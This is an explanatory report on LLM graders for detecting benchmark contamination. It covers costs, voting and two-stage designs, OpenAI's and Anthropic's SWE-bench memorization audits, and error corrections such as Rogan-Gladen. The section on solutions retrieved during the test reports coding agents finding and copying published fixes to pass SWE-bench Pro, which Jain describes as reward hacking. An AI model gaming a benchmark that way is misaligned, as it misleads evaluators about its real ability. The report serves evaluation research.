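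An examiner starting now would probably use a newer grader, since Azure's *o3 mini* catalog page lists that model as deprecated. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80% in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, Luna now costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while the mid-range Terra costs $2 and $12.

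If these models used as many tokens as o3-mini did, the 3,600 answers would cost:

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3-mini, as billed in the DCR comparison | $12 | $40 | $86 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $3 | $11 | $23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $31 | $108 | $232 |

Luna would probably cost much less than this, because it tends to reason briefly. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main run, which used medium effort by default, it wrote only about 100 reasoning tokens per judgment. The 5,003 judgments cost $1.84 in total, even though the prompts were more than three times as long as the DCR ones. At that rate, 3,600 judgments would cost about $1.30, or $1.65 at high effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost about $15 at medium effort and $31 at high.

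Nobody has published Luna's accuracy on the DCR answers, so its low price alone doesn't make it the better grader. But there is some evidence that cheap models can match expensive ones when they have a reference. In Grayzel's comparison, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human graders on 87.5% of the proofs for $0.32, while Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% for $32.45. The 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, so the two models were about equally accurate, though Opus cost about 100 times as much.

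### Majority votes

Three o3-mini runs at the unlabeled setting would cost $37, slightly less than one run at medium effort. If the runs made independent mistakes, their majority vote would grade 92.6% of the answers correctly, matching high effort at less than half the cost.

Runs of the same model don't make independent mistakes. Grayzel ran three cheap models three times each on the 200 proofs and took each model's majority verdict. If GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes had been independent, voting would have raised its agreement from 84% to about 93%, but it reached only 84.7%. The other two models gained 0.9 and 1.3 points. A similar gain for o3-mini would bring it to about 84% or 85%, short of the 87.2% it reached in one run at medium effort.

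Combining different models isn't reliably better than using one. Grayzel's majority vote of three cheap models cost about five times as much as GPT-OSS-120B alone and agreed with the human graders slightly less often in the main run. Requiring a unanimous vote can still help. When Grayzel passed a proof only if all three GPT-OSS-120B runs had passed it, agreement rose to 88.8%, because this filtered out occasional false passes. An examiner could similarly require three "yes" verdicts before reporting contamination, but would then miss more real cases.

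### Sending uncertain answers to high effort

A two-stage design grades every answer cheaply, then regrades the least certain ones at high effort. Suppose o3-mini first judges all 3,600 answers at the unlabeled setting for $12.48 and makes 599 mistakes, counting every disagreement with the human labels as a mistake. The examiner then sends the least certain quarter, 900 answers, to high effort. This adds $21.51 if these answers use an average number of tokens, bringing the total to $33.99.

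The total number of mistakes depends on the share x of the first stage's 599 mistakes that fall in that quarter. The first stage leaves 599(1 − x) mistakes among the answers it keeps. If the same share of the 279 high-effort mistakes falls in that quarter, the second stage adds 279x, for a total of 599 − 320x.

| Share of mistakes in the uncertain quarter | Mistakes left | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
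| 25% (no better than picking at random) | 519 | 85.6% |
| 44% | 458 | 87.3% |
| 60% | 407 | 88.7% |

Grading every answer at medium effort costs $40.37 and leaves 460 mistakes. The two-stage design therefore makes fewer mistakes, and costs less, if the uncertain quarter of answers contains at least 44% of the mistakes. None of these versions comes close to the 92.25% accuracy of grading every answer at high effort.

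Starting with the cheapest grader can cost more and leave more mistakes than grading every answer at medium effort. For example, if gpt-4o-mini judged the answers first and the examiner sent half of them to high effort, the total would be $43. Even if that half contained 70% of both graders' mistakes, 539 mistakes would remain.

The examiner also needs a measure of uncertainty, which the DCR prompt doesn't provide. The examiner could run the first stage twice and send on the answers whose verdicts differ. When Rao and Callison-Burch repeated 82 of Luna's judgments, 11 changed. Alternatively, the examiner could use a decision model, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are billed only for input, so at list prices the 3,600 answers would cost about 11 cents to process with Jev and 5 cents with Decider.

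Rao and Callison-Burch simulated two-stage designs with each decision model as the first stage. In their main comparison, which used Jev as the first stage, a design that matched the best language model cost less than half as much on seven of the nine sets. Accuracy improved little. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the confidence threshold, no design with the inexpensive language models beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points.

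The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. At high reasoning effort, they repeated 97%. A two-stage design never passes the first grader's confident mistakes to the second grader, which in these tests would usually have made them too.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* describes a different approach, in which a small trained program identifies in advance the cases that need reasoning. On data like the program's training set, this approach matched the accuracy of reasoning on every case at about half the cost. The researchers trained the program on 40,000 labeled comparisons, far more than anyone checking a benchmark for contamination is likely to have.

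### Picking a setting in practice

For a single inspected model with 80 answers, high effort on o3-mini costs $1.63 more than the unlabeled setting, so there is little reason to economize. For 3,600 answers, a two-stage design isn't worth building if the grader is as cheap as Luna, because even at o3-mini's token counts it would save only about $14 compared with high effort throughout.

For larger jobs, the examiner can run every setting on the same labeled answers. Testing all three o3-mini settings on 200 answers would cost about $7.70. The examiner should then look at the answers where two settings disagree, since *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* points out that paired tests are more sensitive than comparing separate margins of error. If high effort corrects 15 verdicts but introduces 5 new errors, accuracy rises by five points, and a gain that large would occur by chance about 4%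 of the time. Confirming a smaller gain would take more than 200 answers.

The examiner should also set the output token limit high enough for the grader to finish its reasoning and give a verdict. Some of Grayzel's graders reached a limit of 32,000 output tokens without giving one. The examiner should have those answers graded again, because counting a missing verdict as "no" would understate the inspected model's contamination.

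## Graders that look for memorized code in SWE-bench answers

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can repair real software. Each problem starts from a bug report or request that developers have already resolved in an open-source project. The model receives it along with the code from before the repair, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. The model succeeds if the patched code passes tests that the model has not seen. The developers' own repair is called the gold patch.

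The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of those problems, which software engineers reviewed in 2024. SWE-bench Pro has 731 problems with longer patches, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 problems in nine programming languages.

The projects are public, so a model may have trained on the gold patches. A grader can use a gold patch as a reference, which the DCR graders lacked. In 2026, three AI companies described graders that look for copied solutions. None published its grader's cost or accuracy against human labels, so we can judge their findings only from the design of each check and other evidence.

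### OpenAI's questioner and judges

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem in SWE-bench Verified, the audit followed these steps:

1. GPT-5 received the problem's ID, description, gold patch and tests.
2. It questioned the inspected model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach in light of earlier replies.
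3. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the problem the reply contained. Each reply received a contamination label on a scale from "none" to "strong".
4. For every "strong" case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of the answer.
5. Staff reviewed the "strong" examples that OpenAI published.

The second judge is necessary because the questioner has access to the gold patch and can reveal parts of it in its hints. Each hint makes it more likely that a model with no prior exposure to the patch could write it, so a match becomes weaker evidence of exposure.

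In one published example, GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 a problem's ID and part of its description, which concerned avoiding a database query when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 replied with a patch for Django, a framework for building websites. The two lines it added matched the gold patch word for word, and they make the login function stop if either the username or the password is missing. The partial description mentioned only the username, so the password condition is stronger evidence of memorization than the username condition.

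OpenAI describes this reply as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines too early in the function. The gold patch first looks for the username under another field name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2's version would reject users who log in that way before looking. The reply is still good evidence of exposure, but a grader with a strict definition of "exact" should not have accepted it as a complete match.

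The other two published examples also differ in strength. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another Django patch when given only the problem's ID, so a leaked hint can't explain the match. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code that a gold patch had removed from Astropy, an astronomy library. Any model taking the test can read those lines in the unrepaired code, and GPT-5's question had already described the change. The quotation shows that Claude Opus 4.5 had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the repair.

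OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. It doesn't report how many problems received each label, so we can't tell from the audit how widespread the exposure was. Some labels may also be wrong. The first judge could label up to 7,500 replies per model (500 problems with 15 turns each), so wrongly calling one clean reply in a thousand "strong" could produce seven or eight false cases per model. The second judge checks for leaked hints and might not catch these errors. Staff reviewed the published examples, but this gives little evidence about errors in the rest and none about exposure that the judge missed.

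On SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model wrote out a complete gold patch. This is some evidence that GPT-5 did not routinely leak the answers, because leaks should have produced many strong cases there too. But Pro's patches are longer and often change several files, so they are harder to reproduce in full, even for a model that trained on them.

Exposure to the original fixes can be especially useful to a model on SWE-bench Verified because some of the tests are faulty. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests require a specific name that the description doesn't give, so a correct fix can fail because it uses a different name. A model exposed to the original fix can reproduce the required name.

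In one such problem, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added the required parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from the release notes without ever seeing SWE-bench. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Anthropic's auditor

In the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to examine the patches that models had written during the test, rather than questioning the model about the benchmark.

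The auditor compares a model's patch with the gold patch and returns a probability, from 0 to 1, that the model memorized the solution. It looks for code copied word for word where other solutions were possible, and for distinctive comments that appear in both patches. Its instructions are to discount any similarity that a competent programmer would produce under the same constraints.

This last instruction applies the likelihood ratio discussed earlier, since lines that nearly every correct repair would contain are not evidence of memorization. But it also means the auditor can't detect a memorized solution when the repair is short and obvious.

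A separate rule-based check flags patches that share a lot of comment text with the gold patch. Comments don't affect whether code passes the tests, and two programmers would rarely write the same long comment, so a long match is strong evidence of copying.

Anthropic doesn't report comparing the auditor's verdicts with human labels. It does describe in detail one attempt in which Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch at the end. Its final patch contained the same helper functions as the gold patch. A grader that sees only the two patches would reasonably label the final patch memorized, although the model may have been able to solve the problem without recalling the gold patch.

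**Comparing pass rates at every threshold.** Anthropic repeated the analysis across the whole range of probability thresholds instead of choosing a single cutoff for memorization. At a threshold of 0.7, for example, it removed every problem on which the auditor had given any model's attempt a probability above 0.7, then recalculated each model's pass rate on the remaining problems. A threshold of 1.0 removes nothing, and lower thresholds remove more problems.

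If Mythos Preview's lead came from memorized solutions that the auditor could recognize, the lead should shrink as the filter becomes stricter. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the problems in each of the three benchmarks, and the lead over Claude Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 percentage points. Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every threshold, apart from random variation when fewer than about 30 problems remained. Anthropic concluded that memorization does not explain the model's improvement on SWE-bench.

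The same chart contains some evidence of memorization. As the filter was loosened to let flagged problems back in, the older models' pass rates fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder problems. We would also expect this pattern if the flagged problems were harder and Mythos Preview was better at hard problems.

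### The dispute over the threshold analysis

One critic, kmdupr33, simulated a lead that comes entirely from memorization and remains after this kind of filtering (*anthropic-error*). In the simulation, an older model solves about 80% of 500 problems. A newer model solves the same problems and also passes half of the ones the older model failed, in every case through memorization. The newer model therefore leads by about 10 points without being any better at programming.

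The simulated detector starts by giving every problem a random memorization score between 0.05 and 0.9. If the newer model has memorized the solution, the detector raises the score by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, capping it at 0.9. Many memorized solutions therefore still score below any given threshold. In the resulting chart, the newer model stays ahead almost everywhere.

However, the simulation filters each model by its own scores, so the two models are compared on different problems. This gives the newer model a lead even when the detector is perfect. A perfect detector would remove the 50 memorized problems from the newer model's set. The newer model would then pass 400 of the remaining 450, or 88.9%, while the older model would still be scored on all 500 and get 80%.

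Anthropic removes a flagged problem for every model. Under that rule, a perfect detector would leave both simulated models with 400 passes out of 450 and no difference between them. We can calculate the average lead that the critic's imperfect detector would leave under each rule:

| Threshold | Lead when each model has its own filter | Lead when a flag removes the problem for all models |
|---:|---:|---:|
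| 1.0 (nothing removed) | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With Anthropic's rule, the false lead falls by more than half at 0.7 and nearly vanishes at 0.3. Mythos Preview's real lead on SWE-bench Verified narrowed much less, by 3.5 points from 13.1, or about a quarter.

The critic's main point still holds after this correction. A detector that assigned scores at random would leave the lead roughly the same at every threshold, whatever had caused it. A stable lead is therefore evidence against memorization only if the detector catches a good share of memorized solutions, and nobody has published that share.

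If the whole 13.1-point lead on SWE-bench Verified came from memorized solutions that Opus 4.6 lacked, we estimate that the auditor's filter would have missed at least 62% to 67% of them. With the filter's threshold at 0.7, a lead of at least 9.6 points remained on the 85% to 92% of problems that passed. That lead equals 8.2% to 8.8% of the full benchmark.

| Benchmark | Lead over Opus 4.6 | Smallest lead left at 0.7 | Memorized solutions missed, if they explain the whole lead |
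|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | at least 54–58% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.1 | 9.6 | at least 62–67% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 24.4 | 20.9 | at least 73–79% |

Anthropic describes 0.7 as a setting meant to catch most memorized solutions, even if it also produces false alarms. If it works as intended, the lead can't be wholly due to memorization. But it could conceivably miss 60% or 70% of memorized solutions. A model might have memorized how developers fixed a bug but write the fix in different code, and the auditor by design discounts solutions that could hardly be written another way.

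The rule-based check only partly resolves this objection. It doesn't depend on a language model's judgment, so it may catch copies that the auditor dismissed. But it too looks for copied text, so it would miss a solution that the model had reworded. The threshold chart also appears to leave this check out, since it shows every problem retained at 1.0, including any that the check flagged.

The internal benchmarks are better evidence because they don't rely on detecting memorization. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview also improved on these private coding benchmarks, which appear in no training data. If so, at least part of the improvement is real. The discussion of memorization includes no scores for these benchmarks, so readers can't check whether the improvement was as large as on SWE-bench.

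Some public results also suggest that Mythos Preview is a much stronger model than Opus 4.6. On the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, held after Mythos Preview's training data ended, it scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Proofs and software repairs are different tasks, but memorizing more code would not produce this gain. Together, the evidence suggests that memorization may have added a few points to Mythos Preview's SWE-bench lead but probably did not produce most of it.

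Anthropic tested the effect of contamination on another benchmark, CharXiv Reasoning, without a detector. The benchmark consists of questions about charts from scientific papers, and a search found most of its question-and-answer pairs in the training data. Staff altered 100 items so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered items than on the originals, which suggests that it gained little from the exposure. Altering a SWE-bench problem is harder because it would require changing the code, the bug and the tests together.

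### What later system cards kept

Anthropic continued to mention the screening for a few months but published less about its results. The blog post *incomparable swe bench pro scores* quotes a footnote from the announcement of Claude Opus 4.7. According to the footnote, Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when Anthropic excluded problems with signs of memorization. The post objects that Anthropic reported only the unfiltered score of 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro and did not identify the flagged problems.

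In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic referred readers to the Mythos Preview analysis for its screening and gave no new filtered results. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 did the same. These references show that Anthropic still stood by the method, but they don't show what the auditor found in the new models' patches.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, no longer mentions memorization screening in its SWE-bench section. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, does not mention it in its SWE-bench section either, and that section also drops SWE-bench Verified. Opus 5 had reached 96.0% on that benchmark, which left little room to show further progress.

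The description of SWE-bench Pro in the cards changed too. The Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 cards describe it as having no public leakage of the correct solutions, although the Mythos Preview card also reports some signs of memorization in Pro. The June and July cards describe the leakage as "reduced", and the September card's description of Pro doesn't mention leakage.

The later cards do include DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that its creators wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. In the July card, Anthropic reports these scores:

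| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% |

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 10.8 points on Pro and 10.7 on DeepSWE. This suggests that the newer Claude models' gains on Pro carry over to unfamiliar problems, though it doesn't test Mythos Preview itself. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is less reassuring, because Sol has the lowest score on Pro and the highest on DeepSWE. The Claude models could have had more exposure to Pro, but differences in the tasks or in how each company ran the tests could also explain the reversal.

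### Solutions retrieved during the test

A model can also copy a repair that it never saw in training. SWE-bench models usually work as agents, which can run programs and take many steps before submitting a patch. If the published repair is accessible during the test, an agent may find it and use it.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used a grader to label whether an agent had retrieved the known solution. The grader read the records of 731 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 attempted SWE-bench Pro at its maximum effort setting. It saw the problem description and everything the agent had done, but not whether the run had passed.

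Hiding each run's result from the auditor was a sensible precaution, because the result could have biased it toward finding cheating in runs that passed and overlooking it in runs that failed. The auditor's labels could still be compared with the pass rate afterwards.

According to the auditor, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the solution. Cursor then blocked the main sources of published fixes and ran the benchmark again. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

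Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the auditor's figure might suggest. If the model had needed every solution it retrieved, its score would have dropped to about 32%. The auditor labeled roughly 400 successes as retrieved, but without access to the sources the model solved only about 100 fewer problems. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of the retrieved problems by itself. A "retrieved" label therefore describes what the agent did in that run, and counting all such runs as failures would understate its ability.

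Even the 14-point fall may overstate the effect of copied solutions, because blocking most internet access, as Cursor did, may also have removed legitimate help such as documentation. Jain treats the difference as an approximation and notes that the gaps depend on the prompt. Agents tried to retrieve solutions more often when told to work without stopping.

The setting also affects comparisons between published scores. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, while Cursor reported 87.1% with open access and 73.0% with restricted access. The comparison is only rough because the two companies used different software to run the agent, but Anthropic's score is much closer to Cursor's restricted-access score, which suggests that retrieval contributed much less to it than to Cursor's open-access score.

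Jain doesn't report a human check of the auditor's labels. Running the auditor on the restricted runs could have partly substituted for one. The known sources were closed in those runs, so almost any "retrieved" label would be a false alarm, and the results would have given an estimate of the auditor's specificity. Auditing Opus 4.6 would also have helped test the auditor, which should have flagged few of the model's successes because its score barely changed.

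Anthropic uses a similar check for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, when models can search the web. For Claude Opus 4.8's results, Opus 4.6 read every transcript and flagged those in which the model appeared to have taken answers from sources about the exam. Anthropic counted the confirmed cases as incorrect. In July, Anthropic reported using the same procedure with Opus 4.8 as the reviewer. Anthropic doesn't say who confirmed the flags or how many there were.

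A patch alone can't show whether a model remembered a solution or looked it up. Anthropic's auditor would give an identical copy of the gold patch a high probability in either case, so some patches it labels "memorized" could have been looked up if the agent had access to the solution. Conversely, Cursor's auditor could miss a repair written from memory, because the record of the run may contain no search to flag.

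To measure exposure to solutions during training, an evaluator should block the model's access to published solutions before running the test. Any distinctive code the model still copies is then much more likely to come from memory, and a grader can look for it by comparing each patch with the gold patch.

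## Detecting and correcting the grader's errors

If a grader keeps making the same kind of mistake, grading more answers won't make the contamination score more accurate. To correct the score, the examiner has to find out which mistakes the grader makes and how often. Most of the evidence about these mistakes comes from studies of other grading tasks, such as marking answers right or wrong.

### Correct answers mistaken for memorized ones

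A model can correctly answer a question about a benchmark item without having seen it, by reasoning, guessing or using general knowledge of the subject. A grader that treats correctness as a sign of exposure will flag these answers too. No study appears to have measured how often contamination graders make this error. The DCR rules make it more likely at L2, where Xu and colleagues counted any accurate answer about the dataset as contaminated.

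To test for this error, the examiner can use items that no model could have memorized. For LIAR2, the examiner would write new political statements in the dataset's style, ask several models whether they are true, and give the answers to the grader as if the statements came from LIAR2. Any answer the grader flags is a false alarm. The examiner should compare the false alarm rates for right and wrong answers. If the grader flags 25% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, it is treating correctness as a sign of memorization. Stronger models give more right answers, so this grader would make them look more contaminated than weaker ones.

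### Invented details and ignored references

A grader without the real figures may accept invented split sizes as signs of exposure. The examiner can test for this by replacing the correct sizes in some answers with equally specific false ones and having the grader judge both versions. A grader that flags both versions equally often is responding to how specific the answers are, not to whether they are true.

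Putting the real figures in the prompt should help, but only if the grader uses them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders use the references they are given in *Judging Against the Reference*, with 13 graders on four question-answering datasets. They replaced each question's reference answer with a false one and told the grader to mark answers against the false one. In one example, they changed the reference for a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who is not a footballer.

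On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Reasoning also helped. Qwen3-30B's accuracy dropped to 49.3% without it and to 85.2% with it. Accuracy was lowest when the answer matched the false reference, because graders often rejected it anyway. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

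A contamination grader could make the same mistake if it has memorized the split sizes of the older LIAR dataset and is given those of LIAR2. The examiner can run the same test by putting altered split sizes in the prompt as the reference. The grader should then output "yes" for an answer with the altered sizes and "no" for one with the real sizes.

### Leniency towards related models

Several studies have found that graders favor answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), graders from four open-weight families chose the better of two answers. Each grader chose its own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more often than the other graders chose those same answers.

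Comparing a grader's ratings of its own model family's answers with its ratings of other models' answers can badly mismeasure this bias, because its own family's answers may be better. Measured this way, the Qwen grader had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi grader had practically none. When Awuni and colleagues compared how different graders rated the same family's answers, both had a bias of 7.6 points.

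*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, is closer to contamination grading because its graders judged one answer at a time as acceptable or unacceptable. They were slightly less likely to call an answer from their own family unacceptable, after controlling for how strict each grader was and how good each model's answers were. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 graders on instruction-following tasks. All 12 estimates showed a preference for the grader's own answers, but the preference was clear in only three. GPT-5's was the largest. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders favored their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not.

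It is less clear whether written criteria prevent the bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of it when GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's answers against a rubric. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where eight models ranked medical answers, graders placed their own family's answers 1.27 positions higher than other graders did. Removing the rubric made little difference. The first study had only one model per family and the second used rankings, so neither shows whether written criteria would prevent the bias in yes-or-no contamination verdicts.

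A grader could also miss exposure because it shares training data with the inspected model. If both models learned LIAR2's split sizes from the same web pages, the grader might classify them as general knowledge. The DCR comparison couldn't reveal either problem, because both graders came from OpenAI and none of the inspected models did.

An examiner with human labels can test for family bias by subtracting the human contamination score from the grader's score for each model family. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) made this comparison for a grader that checked whether recommended products existed. The grader's rate was too low by almost the same amount for Claude (4.1 points), which came from the same company as the grader, as for the other three models (3.9 points).

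### Verdicts that change with the prompt, run or version

Thakur and colleagues found that graders were sensitive to the length and quality of their instructions. Many graders sometimes marked an answer wrong even when it matched the reference word for word. Adding a few exact copies of reference answers to the test set will therefore catch basic failures with little effort.

The order of the texts in the prompt can also affect the grader's judgment. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers being compared, the graders picked a different winner 55.4% of the time. A contamination grader doesn't have to pick a winner, so it may be less sensitive to order. But if its prompt contains both an answer and a real benchmark entry, the examiner should test both orders.

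Changes in wording probably matter most for borderline answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, graders with and without a rubric agreed on which of two answers was better 91.5% of the time, but they ranked eight answers in the same order only 16.1% of the time.

The examiner can find unstable verdicts by keeping about 200 labeled answers and grading them again with a reworded prompt, in a second run, and whenever the model changes. The examiner should count the verdicts that changed in each direction, because accuracy stays the same if the grader makes as many new mistakes as it corrects. Xu and colleagues used dated versions of their graders, gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 and o3-mini-2025-01-31, which is good practice because a provider can switch an undated name to a new model without the examiner noticing.

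### How errors change the contamination score

Suppose that S is the contamination score a human annotator would give. The grader flags contaminated answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and clean answers at a rate of one minus its specificity. The score we observe is therefore, on average,

$$\text{observed} = S \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-S)\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

For a clean model, S is zero and every flag is a false alarm. If sensitivity and specificity both equal the overall accuracy, a clean model scores about 17% with the 83.36%-accurate o3-mini grader and about 8% with the 92.25%-accurate one. With 20 questions per level, that is three or four false flags with the less accurate grader and one or two with the other.

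| True score | Observed, both rates 83.36% | Observed, both rates 92.25% | Observed, sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.85 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Grader errors raise low scores and lower high ones. If the two error rates are equal, these effects cancel at a true score of 0.50. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, they cancel at 0.75, so the grader overstates contamination in most cases.

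The equal rates are an assumption, since Xu and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity. The two can differ a lot in other tasks. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, reports a grader that agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It correctly marked 85% of the correct answers and 97% of the incorrect ones, so it put the share of correct answers at 62.1%, compared with 72.0% for the human raters. A contamination grader with the same two rates would flag only 3% of a clean model's answers, but it would miss 15% of contaminated answers.

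### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If we know sensitivity and specificity, we can work backwards from the observed score. Collecting the terms that contain S gives

$$\text{observed} = (1-\text{specificity}) + S\,(\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1)$$

and solving for S gives

$$S = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model graders.

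Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, and flags 30% of the answers. The corrected score is

$$S = \frac{0.30+0.85-1}{0.95+0.85-1} = \frac{0.15}{0.80} \approx 0.19$$

Out of 100 answers, the grader flagged about 18 of the 19 contaminated ones and 12 of the 81 clean ones, so about two in five of its flags were false.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the grader separates contaminated from clean answers. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags both kinds equally often. The correction divides any error in the observed score by J, so it is unstable when the grader is weak. An error of 4 points in the observed score becomes 5 points in the corrected score when J is 0.8, and 20 points when J is 0.2.

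The formula can also give a negative result when the grader flags fewer answers than expected from its false-alarm rate. With the rates above, an observed score of 0.10 becomes −0.06, which researchers usually report as zero. A negative result can easily occur by chance with 20 answers, so a corrected score of zero doesn't prove that the model is clean.

### Estimating the error rates from human labels

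To estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, the examiner has annotators independently label a random sample of the graded answers, then compares their labels with the grader's. The correction therefore recovers the score the annotators would have given, which may itself be wrong about whether the model was exposed to the benchmark. The grader's errors can't be corrected without such a sample, which is also why the dispute over Anthropic's memorization thresholds remains open.

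In an invented example, a set contains 1,100 answers at one contamination level. Annotators label a random 200 of them and judge 40 contaminated. The grader flags 38 of those 40 and 24 of the 160 clean answers, so its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.85. It flags 270 of the other 900 answers, or 30%.

The corrected score of 0.19 is uncertain because all three inputs come from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine the uncertainties in this formula, apart from some small-sample adjustments:

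$$\mathrm{Var}(S) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-S)^2\,q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{S^2\,q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Here p is the observed score on n answers, q₁ is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ contaminated answers, and q₀ is the specificity estimated from m₀ clean ones. In the example, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, because most answers are clean and a small change in the false-alarm rate affects all the clean ones. With an unlimited number of graded answers, the margin would still be 5.8 points.

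Lee, Zeng and colleagues also calculate how to divide the human labels between the two kinds of answer. For these rates, the best division is about four clean answers for every contaminated one, which is also the ratio in the random sample. At a much lower base rate, a random sample would have too few contaminated answers to measure sensitivity well.

Small samples can make the correction useless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. A perfect result on a small sample can also mislead. If a grader catches all 40 contaminated answers, its estimated sensitivity is 100%, but a grader with a true sensitivity of 93% would catch all 40 about 5% of the time. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore assigns each rate a range of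 plausible values, even when the sample contains no errors.

Another way to get the margin is to resample the data many times and repeat the whole correction each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this 10,000 times for a grader that compared points made by different peer reviewers. Each round redrew the scientific papers and both error rates. In contamination grading, the examiner should redraw whole test questions, since answers to the same question tend to share errors. This would usually give a wider margin than the formula.

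*Validating the Comparison* used 288 labeled cases to estimate the grader's error rates, then used those rates to correct the results on 300 other cases. The interval for the corrected difference between two test conditions included zero. More labels from outside those 300 would have narrowed the interval, but the study would still have had to assume that the grader made errors at the same rates in both sets.

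### Prediction-powered inference

The same human labels support a second correction, prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the grader's sensitivity or specificity. It subtracts the annotators' flag rate from the grader's flag rate on the labeled sample, then subtracts that difference from the grader's rate on the remaining answers. In the example, the grader flagged 62 of the 200 labeled answers (31%) and the annotators flagged 40 (20%). The grader's rate is 11 points too high, so the correction lowers its 30% on the other 900 answers to 19%.

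*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen when samples are large. It also analyzes a tuned version, PPI++, which starts from the human score and weights the grader's results according to their quality. That weight would be about 0.49 here.

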